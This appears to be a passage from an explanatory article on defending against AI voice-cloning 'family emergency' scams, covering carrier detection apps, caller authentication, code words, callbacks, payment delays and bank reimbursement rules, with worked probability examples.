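She also has reason to be careful when the telephone detector raises no alarm. If the caller's story had already made her think a clone was as likely as not, the chance of a clone is still about 19%.

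### What phones and carriers offer

A scam detector could recognise the request for money and trigger a check of the voice. Some South Korean services already combine several kinds of tool. Asia Business Daily reports that KT, one of the country's three big mobile carriers, offers an app called Whowho that analyses what the caller says, compares the voice with known speakers and looks for synthetic speech. Android users on other carriers can use it too.

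The calling app from LG Uplus, another carrier, checks for synthetic speech. It also repurposes speaker verification to compare the caller's voice with recordings of known criminals. A cloned voice would probably not match any of those recordings, but the voice of the stranger who takes over the call might.

Asia Business Daily's *Catching Voice Phishing in Just 5 Seconds... LG Uplus Commercializes 'Anti-DeepVoice'* reports that LG Uplus trained its synthetic-speech check on about 3,000 hours of audio from some two million calls, or about five seconds per call. The company says the check also needs roughly five seconds of speech. If it finds an altered voice, the app shows a warning.

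According to *Case Study*, from the mobile industry's trade body GSMA, LG Uplus detected more than 5,500 calls with manipulated voices in the first month. This is the company's own count, and without a false alarm rate we can't tell how many of those calls contained synthetic speech. A check that wrongly flagged 0.1% of genuine calls would produce 5,500 false alarms from 5.5 million genuine calls.

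SK Telecom, the third carrier, has added a feature that notifies members of the user's family when its software detects a scam call, according to OECD's *SK Telecom Launches AI-Driven Family Alert System to Prevent Voice Phishing* (2026). Fraudsters work hard to stop relatives from talking to one another, but an automatic alert goes out even if the victim obeys the caller. It could also reach the relative whose voice the fraudster copied, who would know at once that the story was false.

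Phone makers have focused on what callers say. Google's Scam Detection first appeared on Pixel phones. In 2026 it spread to Samsung's Galaxy S26 series and newer folding phones (Siddiqui and AssembleDebug, 2026, *Scam Detection could be coming to Galaxy S27*). An update in October 2026 let Android hang up on callers posing as a bank (Pogorelec, 2026, *Android adds AI-powered scam alerts, hangs up on bank impostors*).

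Software can detect bank impostors more easily than false relatives. When Google previewed its scam warnings, it used the example of a reminder that banks never ask customers to move money to keep it safe. There is no such rule for relatives, since a daughter may really need money for a tow truck. The software might do better with a fake bail officer or kidnapper, whose demands for secrecy and quick payment are less common in genuine calls.

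Samsung appears to be preparing a broader service that would warn users about scam conversations, known scammers' voices and AI-altered voices. Siddiqui and AssembleDebug (2026) found text for these warnings in a test version of Samsung's phone software, as they report in *Samsung prepares Scam Detection and deepfake alerts for calls on WhatsApp, Telegram*. The phone itself would analyze calls in WhatsApp, Telegram and other apps. The service would apparently start in South Korea, but Samsung had not announced it.

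### Checking where the call comes from

Call authentication checks the caller's number and does not analyze the voice. In the United States, phone companies use a system called STIR/SHAKEN, in which the caller's phone company attaches a digital signature to vouch for the number. The receiving company checks the signature, and the phone may then show a label such as "Verified Number". Phone companies also label suspicious calls with warnings such as "Scam Likely".

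*(Blind) Users Really Do Heed Aural Telephone Scam Warnings* (Sharevski, Vander Loop and colleagues, 2024) notes that scammers find ways around the system and that carriers sometimes mislabel legitimate calls. A verified number also doesn't show what the caller intends. If the man who called Del Mastro had rented a local line, his number could have been genuine.

Google introduced a more specific check on Pixel phones in June 2026. It uses RCS, the system behind modern text messaging, to confirm that a call that appears to be from a saved contact was really made from that person's phone (Mehta, 2026, *Samsung's Phone app could start checking if calls from contacts are being spoofed*). Samsung phones may get a similar feature, judging by their software. A fraudster who displayed the daughter's number would fail this check however good his clone was.

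The check needs an internet connection and covers only saved contacts, so a fraudster can avoid it by calling from an unknown number and saying that the daughter has lost her phone. The check would still take away one of his best ways to make a mother expect her daughter's voice. When Sharevski and colleagues interviewed 72 people about unwanted calls, 52 said they considered whether they knew the number.

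### Asking the caller to perform a task

Another approach, called challenge-response, is to give the caller a task that people can do easily but cloning software may do badly. Hong and colleagues cite one such system, *Pitch* (Mittal, Jakobsson and colleagues, 2025), which helps people tag deepfake calls.

The task could be to whisper a sentence, sing a line or repeat an odd phrase. Any unexpected request would defeat a fraudster who had only prepared clips. A fraudster using live voice conversion could perform the task himself, but a whisper might still cause problems because it has no pitch for the conversion software to track. Such weaknesses may not last, since developers can train their software on whispering and singing.

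In a family emergency scam, the fraudster has an easier way to avoid the task. He can say that the daughter is too upset to talk, or that he has taken the phone away from her. A mother who believes someone is holding her daughter may also be afraid to ask for a song. If software set the task automatically, she wouldn't have to ask, but a real daughter calling from a hospital might refuse or fail to understand.

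### Whether people act on a warning

A warning from detection software doesn't help if the person on the phone ignores it. Sharevski and colleagues tested spoken warnings on 36 legally blind and 36 sighted Americans. They invited the participants to an interview about unwanted online communication and called them with a recorded scam the day before it. The recording offered a lower interest rate or threatened legal action over a Social Security number, and told the person to press 1.

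A third of the participants received the scam call without a warning. Another third first heard a warning that the call was likely a scam and that they should hang up immediately or otherwise proceed with caution. The rest heard a longer warning that included a reason, such as that government agencies never ask about Social Security numbers by phone.

Only two people pressed 1. Both were blind and had heard the longer warning. One pressed it by accident while using a screen reader. The other did it on purpose to waste the scammer's time and so keep him from calling "some poor little old lady".

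The paper's title says that people heed such warnings, and 17 people hung up after listening to one. But none of the 24 people who got no warning pressed 1 either, so the experiment can't show that warnings reduced compliance. Most of the 72 let the call go to voicemail. The scams were also recorded messages from an unknown number, which are easy to ignore, whereas a mother who thinks she has just heard her daughter crying has a strong reason to stay on the line.

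The interviews are more useful for designing a warning. Sighted people mostly preferred an on-screen warning, which they could take in at a glance, while blind people welcomed a spoken one. A parent with the phone to her ear can't see the screen, so a sound or vibration may serve her better. Some participants, including a lawyer who objected on behalf of clients, would refuse any system that listened to their calls.

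One participant suggested recording the warnings in the user's own voice, because scammers could not easily imitate it. With current cloning software, they could.

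## Checking the caller without relying on the voice

A family can check a caller who sounds like a relative by calling the relative back on her usual number, asking for a secret she shares with the family, or checking with her flatmate. Cloning her voice doesn't give a fraudster control of her number, knowledge of the secret or the flatmate's help.

American agencies already recommend several such checks. The FBI alert *Criminals Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Financial Fraud* (3 December 2024) advises families to agree on a secret word or phrase. It also advises people to hang up on a caller who claims to represent a bank or other organisation, look up the organisation's number and ring it themselves. When the caller claims to be a relative, the FTC recommends calling or messaging that relative on a number known to be right, even if the caller says not to.

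The FTC repeated its warning in November 2026 in an alert about callers posing as grandchildren. According to CyberSec24's *FTC Warns Families About Grandkid Emergency Scams* (2026), the agency warned that fraudsters can fake both voice and video, and often demand secrecy and quick payment by wire transfer, cryptocurrency, payment app or gift card. CyberSec24 also recommends a code word, though this is its own suggestion and not the FTC's.

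The FBI also tells people to listen closely to a caller's tone and choice of words. This can help someone who knows the voice well notice something wrong, but hearing nothing wrong is weak evidence that the caller is genuine. Being able to hold a conversation with the caller also proves little. Switzerland's national cyber security office (NCSC) warns in *Week 31* (2026) that a fraudster can talk in a cloned voice in real time.

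### Asking for a code word

A code word is a secret word or phrase that a family agrees on in advance and asks for when a call seems suspicious. A fraudster would have to know it to pass, and recordings of the relative won't contain it unless someone has said it on camera.

A family's code word can be simple because a caller gets only one or two guesses before the listener becomes suspicious, whereas a website password may have to withstand millions of guesses by a computer. If a family picked a word at random from 2,000 common ones, a single guess would have a 1 in 2,000 chance of being right. The greater risks are that the word leaks or that a relative forgets it.

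*Safe Phrases*, by Starling Bank, a British bank that campaigns for their use, recommends a simple but random phrase that differs from the family's other passwords and that relatives share in person. Germain's *The secret codewords that scammers hate* (2026) suggests an inside joke, which is easier to remember. A family that has told the joke in an online video should pick another.

A fraudster could also trick a relative into revealing the word. He might ring the daughter in a clone of her mother's voice, say that somebody has been impersonating the family, and ask her to confirm the word. Then he could ring the mother in a clone of the daughter's voice and use it. Relatives can prevent this by giving the word only on calls they made themselves. A daughter who rings home for help can still give it, because she placed the call. Asking a caller "Is the word marmalade?" would also give it away.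 *Question EVERYTHING*, advice from the police and crime commissioner for Surrey, England, says people should never prompt a caller with personal information.

People won't ask for a code word on every call. One expert whom Germain quotes doesn't ask his wife for their code word when she wants him to pick up milk, but would if she said she had been in an accident and needed money. He decides based on what she requests, so he doesn't have to find the call suspicious first.

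Suppose a real relative in distress gives the right word 90% of the time and a fraudster gives it 1% of the time. The relative is then 90 times as likely as the fraudster to give the right word. By comparison, a real daughter's voice was only about 1.2 times as likely to convince her mother as a clone that fools the mother 85% of the time. If 50 genuine urgent requests for money arrive for every cloned one, as in the detector example, hearing the right word lowers the chance of fraud from about 1 in 50 to about 1 in 4,500.

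If a caller gives the wrong agreed word, the probability of fraud rises only to about 17%. Most callers who failed would be real relatives who had forgotten the word, so a wrong answer should lead to another check before anyone refuses to help. The probabilities behind this figure are guesses, but the conclusion holds whenever genuine calls greatly outnumber fraudulent ones and some relatives forget.

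A fraudster can also avoid being asked for a family's secret word. The EFF, an American digital rights group, describes callers who bring a fake police officer or kidnapper onto the line, and nobody would expect that person to know the word. It therefore protects a family only if they have agreed what to do when the supposed relative can't or won't give it.

Some criminals use passwords of their own. WRGA's *Fake federal agents push seniors to turn savings into gold bars* (2026) reports that fraudsters posing as FTC agents persuaded retirees to hand gold bars to couriers and used secret passwords such as "tulip". A password that the caller supplies shows only that the courier works with the caller.

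### Asking about a shared memory

Families who never agreed on a code word can ask a question that only the relative should be able to answer. Surrey PCC suggests asking for exact details of a shared memory. A fraudster would have to know or guess the answer, and he may have researched the family. The FTC's *Examples of Family Emergency Scams* warns that a caller may already know the listener's name and address, among other things.

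Questions about a pet's name, a school or last summer's holiday are weak checks because the answers may be on social media. Better questions concern something dull that nobody photographed, such as what broke in the kitchen the last time the grandson visited. The question should also have many plausible answers, so that it is hard to guess. If the real grandson answers correctly 95% of the time and a fraudster guesses correctly 20% of the time, the grandson is 4.75 times as likely to answer correctly. With three such questions, he is about 107 times as likely to get them all right, but only if a fraudster who knows one answer is no more likely to know the others. A fraudster who has read the family's posts may know all three.

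The person answering can also mention something untrue. A grandmother might ask whether Uncle Peter has arrived yet when there is no Uncle Peter. A caller who says that Peter is on his way is almost certainly a fraudster. A confused reply is weaker evidence that the caller is genuine, because a careful fraudster could also ask who she meant.

The main advantage of asking about a shared memory is that it needs no preparation, but the listener has to think of a good question while frightened. A family can avoid this by choosing the question beforehand, which then works much like a code word.

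### Ending the call and ringing back

A callback means ending the call and ringing the relative on a number already known to be theirs. The calling side supplies the number shown on an incoming call, so a fraudster can fake it. A callback works against this spoofing because the telephone network looks up where the relative's number currently connects and rings that phone, so a fraudster who has only faked the caller ID can't answer.

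If someone rings the daughter back on her usual number, the scammer could answer only if he controlled her number or phone. He could do a SIM swap, which means persuading her mobile company to move her number to a SIM card in his own phone. He could also set up call forwarding on her line, or steal her phone and unlock it. All of these take more work than spoofing her number, and he would have to repeat that work for each family. Someone who rings back through a messaging app has to trust that nobody has taken over the daughter's account there.

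The mother must also choose the number herself. If she presses redial after a call from an unknown number, or calls a number that a supposed lawyer gives her for the police station, she may reach the fraudsters again. On some older landlines, the line could stay open for a while if only the person who had received the call hung up, and fraudsters exploited this by playing a recorded dial tone. Using a different phone avoids this problem.

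More often, the callback will fail because the daughter doesn't pick up. Suppose she misses 40% of calls on an ordinary day and would miss 90% if she really had lost her phone. An unanswered call is then 2.25 times as likely if the emergency is real, which would raise the chance that the story is true from 50% to about 69%. A frightened parent is likely to treat the unanswered call as proof, and a fraudster can exploit this by ringing the daughter at the same time to keep her line busy.

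In the kidnapping version of the scam, the caller keeps the victim on the line to prevent a callback. Hanging up seems dangerous, so people need a way to check the threat during the call. Someone else in the room can ring the relative from another phone. A person who is alone can usually send a text without ending the call, and the caller won't hear it. Deborah Del Mastro mouthed to her husband that their daughter, Sarah, had been kidnapped, and texted the caller photographs of her payment receipts. She could just as silently have written her husband a note asking him to ring Sarah at work, or texted Sarah, though the caller was working hard to leave her no time to think of it.

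### Reaching a second person

If the relative doesn't answer, the FTC (2023) advises, in a leaflet about grandchild scams, ringing someone who may know where they are. If a mother tries four people who each answer 60% of the time, the chance that at least one picks up is 1 − 0.4⁴, or about 97%, though it is lower in the middle of the night, when all four are asleep. A flatmate or a colleague is more likely to know where her daughter is than an aunt in another city, so it helps parents of grown children to save a few of those numbers in advance.

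A fraudster could defeat this check only by controlling the phones of everyone the mother might ring, but he can add people to his own call. Arshad describes how a finance worker at a multinational firm in Hong Kong paid out HK$200 million, about $25.6 million, in 2024. The worker had suspected fraud but put the doubts aside because the other people on a video call, all of them fake, looked and sounded like colleagues. A "lawyer" or "police officer" who confirms the grandson's story doesn't make it more credible either, since the grandmother didn't choose whom to ask.

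Fraudsters try to stop victims from consulting anyone. Emily Wu, an attorney at the FTC, writes that the "grandchild" may mention a gag order or say that he doesn't want his parents to know. A gag order may limit what people say publicly about a case, but a grandmother can still call her grandson's father about bail. If a family refuses to keep such calls secret, the fraudster would have to find another way to stop relatives from checking with each other.

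A real grandson may also ask for secrecy because he is ashamed. His grandmother can respect that by checking with someone other than his parents, such as his sister or a friend. If she has already agreed to keep quiet, her family may still notice that something is wrong. Eva Velasquez of the Identity Theft Resource Center told Roy, in *Signs a relative may be caught in a scam*, that remarks such as "I can't tell you about it" are a reason to ask more questions.

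### Waiting before paying

If a mother can only pay or refuse, paying can be rational even when she is nearly sure the voice is fake, because abandoning her daughter would be so much worse than losing $5,400. Checking the caller gives her a third choice with a much smaller downside.

If a ten-minute delay would do a real daughter $10 worth of harm, checking first is better whenever the chance of fraud exceeds 10 / 5,410, or about 0.2%. Few urgent requests for money from an unfamiliar number have a chance of fraud that low. If the mother would have to wait overnight, doing perhaps $500 worth of harm to a daughter stranded by the roadside, she should wait only if the chance of fraud is above about 8.5%. So nearly everyone should ring back, but they should accept a long wait only if they have some further reason for suspicion.

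The method of payment can give someone a reason to refuse a caller's request for money without judging the voice. The FTC's rule is never to send cash, gift cards, cryptocurrency or money transfers in response to such a call. To get around it, a fraudster would need a payment method that seems ordinary to the victim but lets him collect the money before she discovers the fraud. A genuine relative can often accept a safer payment. If her child's car really needs towing, for example, a mother can look up the garage and pay it directly by credit card.

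### Children, forgetful relatives and lost phones

A family's plan has to work for its least reliable members, including children. *The Grandparent Scam Has a New Target* (Collier, 2026) reports a police warning that scammers may be ringing children instead of grandparents. A child has little money but may know where a parent keeps a bank card or when the adults will be home. The National Cybersecurity Alliance, an American non-profit, includes families among the groups that should consider a safe word. A young child shouldn't have to question a caller, though, and can learn to hang up and ring a parent or fetch an adult. Young children also tell their friends things, so the family should use a different word to check callers who ask a grandparent for money.

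In a typical emergency call, the person asking for help has to remember the code word, and the older relative only has to ask for it. A grandmother with a poor memory can so keep the word on a card beside the phone, along with the numbers of two relatives. A caller overseas can't see the card, though a visitor could. If she can no longer follow several steps, the card can have a single instruction, such as "Hang up and ring Anna".

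Helping the caller remember the codeword is harder, because he may be injured or terrified. *Why you need a family codeword or phrase right now*, from the consumer website Scambusters, recommends a backup code and a personal question for relatives who forget. It also recommends changing the word at least once a year, which must cause some of the forgetting. A family that struggles to remember one word might do better to change it only after someone has used it on a doubtful call or told an outsider.

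A son who really has lost his phone will ring from an unfamiliar number, and if his mother calls his usual one she will reach voicemail or a thief. A code word is most useful here because it works on any phone. If he has forgotten it, she can ask which hospital, hotel or police station he is in, find its number herself and ring it. Staff may refuse to discuss an adult with a stranger, but they may agree to pass on a message asking him to call.

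### One call with two endings

Suppose Ruth, who is 74, gets a call from an unknown number. A voice that sounds like her grandson Daniel's says he has caused a car accident and is at a police station. A lawyer comes on the line and says Daniel needs $6,000 for bail today. The family has a code word and a backup.

| What Ruth does | If the caller is a fraudster | If the caller is Daniel |
|---|---|---|
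| Asks Daniel for the code word | He sobs that he can't think, and the lawyer takes over | He is shaken and gets it wrong |
| Asks which station he is in and hangs up | The lawyer mentions a gag order, then rings her again twice | The lawyer names the station and says that Daniel will wait |
| Rings Daniel's usual number | Voicemail, because he is in a lecture | Voicemail, because the police have his phone |
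| Rings his mother, then his flatmate | The flatmate says he is on campus and goes to find him | Neither has heard from him since the morning |
| Looks up the station's number and rings it | She doesn't need to, because Daniel rings her from his own phone | An officer passes on a message, and Daniel rings back with the backup word |
| Decides about the money | She pays nothing and reports the call | She and his mother pay the court directly |

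The code word and the first callback gave Ruth much the same results in both cases, so from those alone she would have had to guess whether the caller was Daniel. She found out by calling the flatmate and the station, though this meant the real Daniel had to wait perhaps an hour.

### What surveys and trials have measured

Nobody seems to have published a reliable count of families with a code word. Pollsters more often ask whether people know about the fraud. In August 2024 Mortar Research surveyed more than 3,000 British adults for Starling Bank, and 46% did not know that voice-cloning scams existed, according to CNN (2024). The Independent's *AI voice cloning scam warning issued by bank* reports that 28% thought they might have been targeted in the past year. That figure reflects only what people suspected, since those who receive such a call can rarely tell a cloned voice from an ordinary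 impostor.

In the same survey, 8% said they would send whatever money a friend or relative requested, even if the call seemed strange. These people would need a habit of ringing back whether or not they feel suspicious, because getting better at recognizing fake voices would not protect them.

Credit One Bank's *AI financial scams have already reached 2 out of 5 US consumers* (2026) reports that 40% of US consumers have faced AI financial scams and that more than 84% have changed their financial behaviour. That change could be anything from checking statements more often to agreeing on a code word with their children.

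The case for code words rests mostly on reasoning. The FBI recommends them without citing a trial, and the participants in *You Creep! It Really Worked!* who favoured them gave their opinion after a simulated scam. A proper trial would need to measure both whether people remember to use the word and whether fraudsters can guess it. If only 30% of terrified parents think to ask for it, even an unguessable word will stop at most 30% of the frauds.

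Rehearsal might raise that share. The Spokesman-Review's *Should you have a family ‘safe word’ against AI voice-spoofing scams?* describes how Dan Woods, a digital security executive and former law enforcement officer, has rehearsed a code word with his daughters, though he admits that he is "a little over the top" about safety. Other families could try a simpler drill, in which a daughter rings from a friend's phone, asks for money and sees whether her father remembers to ask for the word. Awareness courses did little to help people pick out AI voices by ear, but one fixed action is probably easier to learn. A drill can't reproduce real terror, so a father who passes it might still forget to ask during a real scam call.

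### The last check, at the bank

A victim who has skipped every other check may still have to get the money from a bank. AARP's BankSafe course trains bank and credit union staff to recognise the financial exploitation of older customers. Researchers at Virginia Tech found that staff who took the course reported more suspected cases and protected more of their customers' money than staff who didn't. The course covers all kinds of exploitation, so the result doesn't show how often a cashier can change the mind of a grandmother who believes her grandson is in jail.

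Fraudsters often prepare the victim for the bank's questions, for example by telling her to say the money is for home repairs. A cashier who asks whether this is a scam will probably hear "no". It may help more to ask whether anyone has told her to keep the payment private, and whether she has spoken to her grandson on his own number.

Banks can also give families time to check by delaying a payment. Since October 2024, British law has let a bank hold a payment for up to 72 hours longer than usual if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. Even a much shorter hold could be enough, since Del Mastro learned the truth from one call to her daughter.

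These holds also delay honest customers. Suppose a bank handles a million payments, 100 of them to fraudsters, and its software holds 60% of the fraudulent payments and 0.1% of the genuine ones. It would hold 60 fraudulent payments and about 1,000 genuine ones, or roughly 17 genuine payments for every fraudulent one. Some of those customers would be buying a house or paying wages that day. A bank can reduce the harm by ringing the customer at once, so that most genuine payments wait only minutes.

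If the money has gone, the victim's chance of getting it back depends on the country and the payment method. *The Grandparent Jail Scam* (Blankenship, 2026) warns Americans that banks won't refund a wire sent to these scammers. US law mainly protects customers against transfers they didn't authorise, and a grandmother who orders the transfer herself has authorised it, even if the caller deceived her.

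Under a stricter rule that Britain introduced in October 2024, banks and payment firms must usually reimburse people tricked into sending a bank transfer, up to £85,000 a claim. The sending and receiving firms split the cost equally, which gives the receiving bank a reason to look for fraudsters among its own customers. Firms may deduct up to £100 and may refuse customers who were grossly negligent, but neither exception applies to customers whose vulnerability left them less able to protect themselves.

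Critics of compulsory reimbursement worry that customers will take less care. That seems a minor concern in a family emergency scam, because a mother who thinks her daughter is in danger isn't weighing her chance of a refund. A more likely problem is that banks will block more genuine payments to limit their losses. The rule also covers only transfers between UK accounts, so it would not have helped Del Mastro, whose first payment went to Mexico through a money transfer service.

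British banks have built other tools against callers who pose as bank staff. Which?'s *New Nationwide call checker tool* explains that customers can ring 159 to reach their bank safely, and that Revolut's app shows customers who open it during a call whether the caller works for Revolut. If a mother opened such an app while on the phone with a fake kidnapper, she would learn only that he doesn't work for her bank. When the app detects a call, it could ask a more useful question, such as whether the caller has told her to make the payment.

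Most of these protections don't apply when the victim pays in cash. SCARS's *Grandparents Scams* reproduces a 2018 FTC analysis in which a quarter of people aged 70 and over who reported how they had paid someone posing as family or a friend said they had sent cash. Wu describes a newer version in which the caller sends someone to the victim's door to collect the cash. The victim's bank sees only a withdrawal, and there is no receiving bank to share the cost or return the money. But the victim has time to ring her grandson, his parents and the police before the courier arrives.
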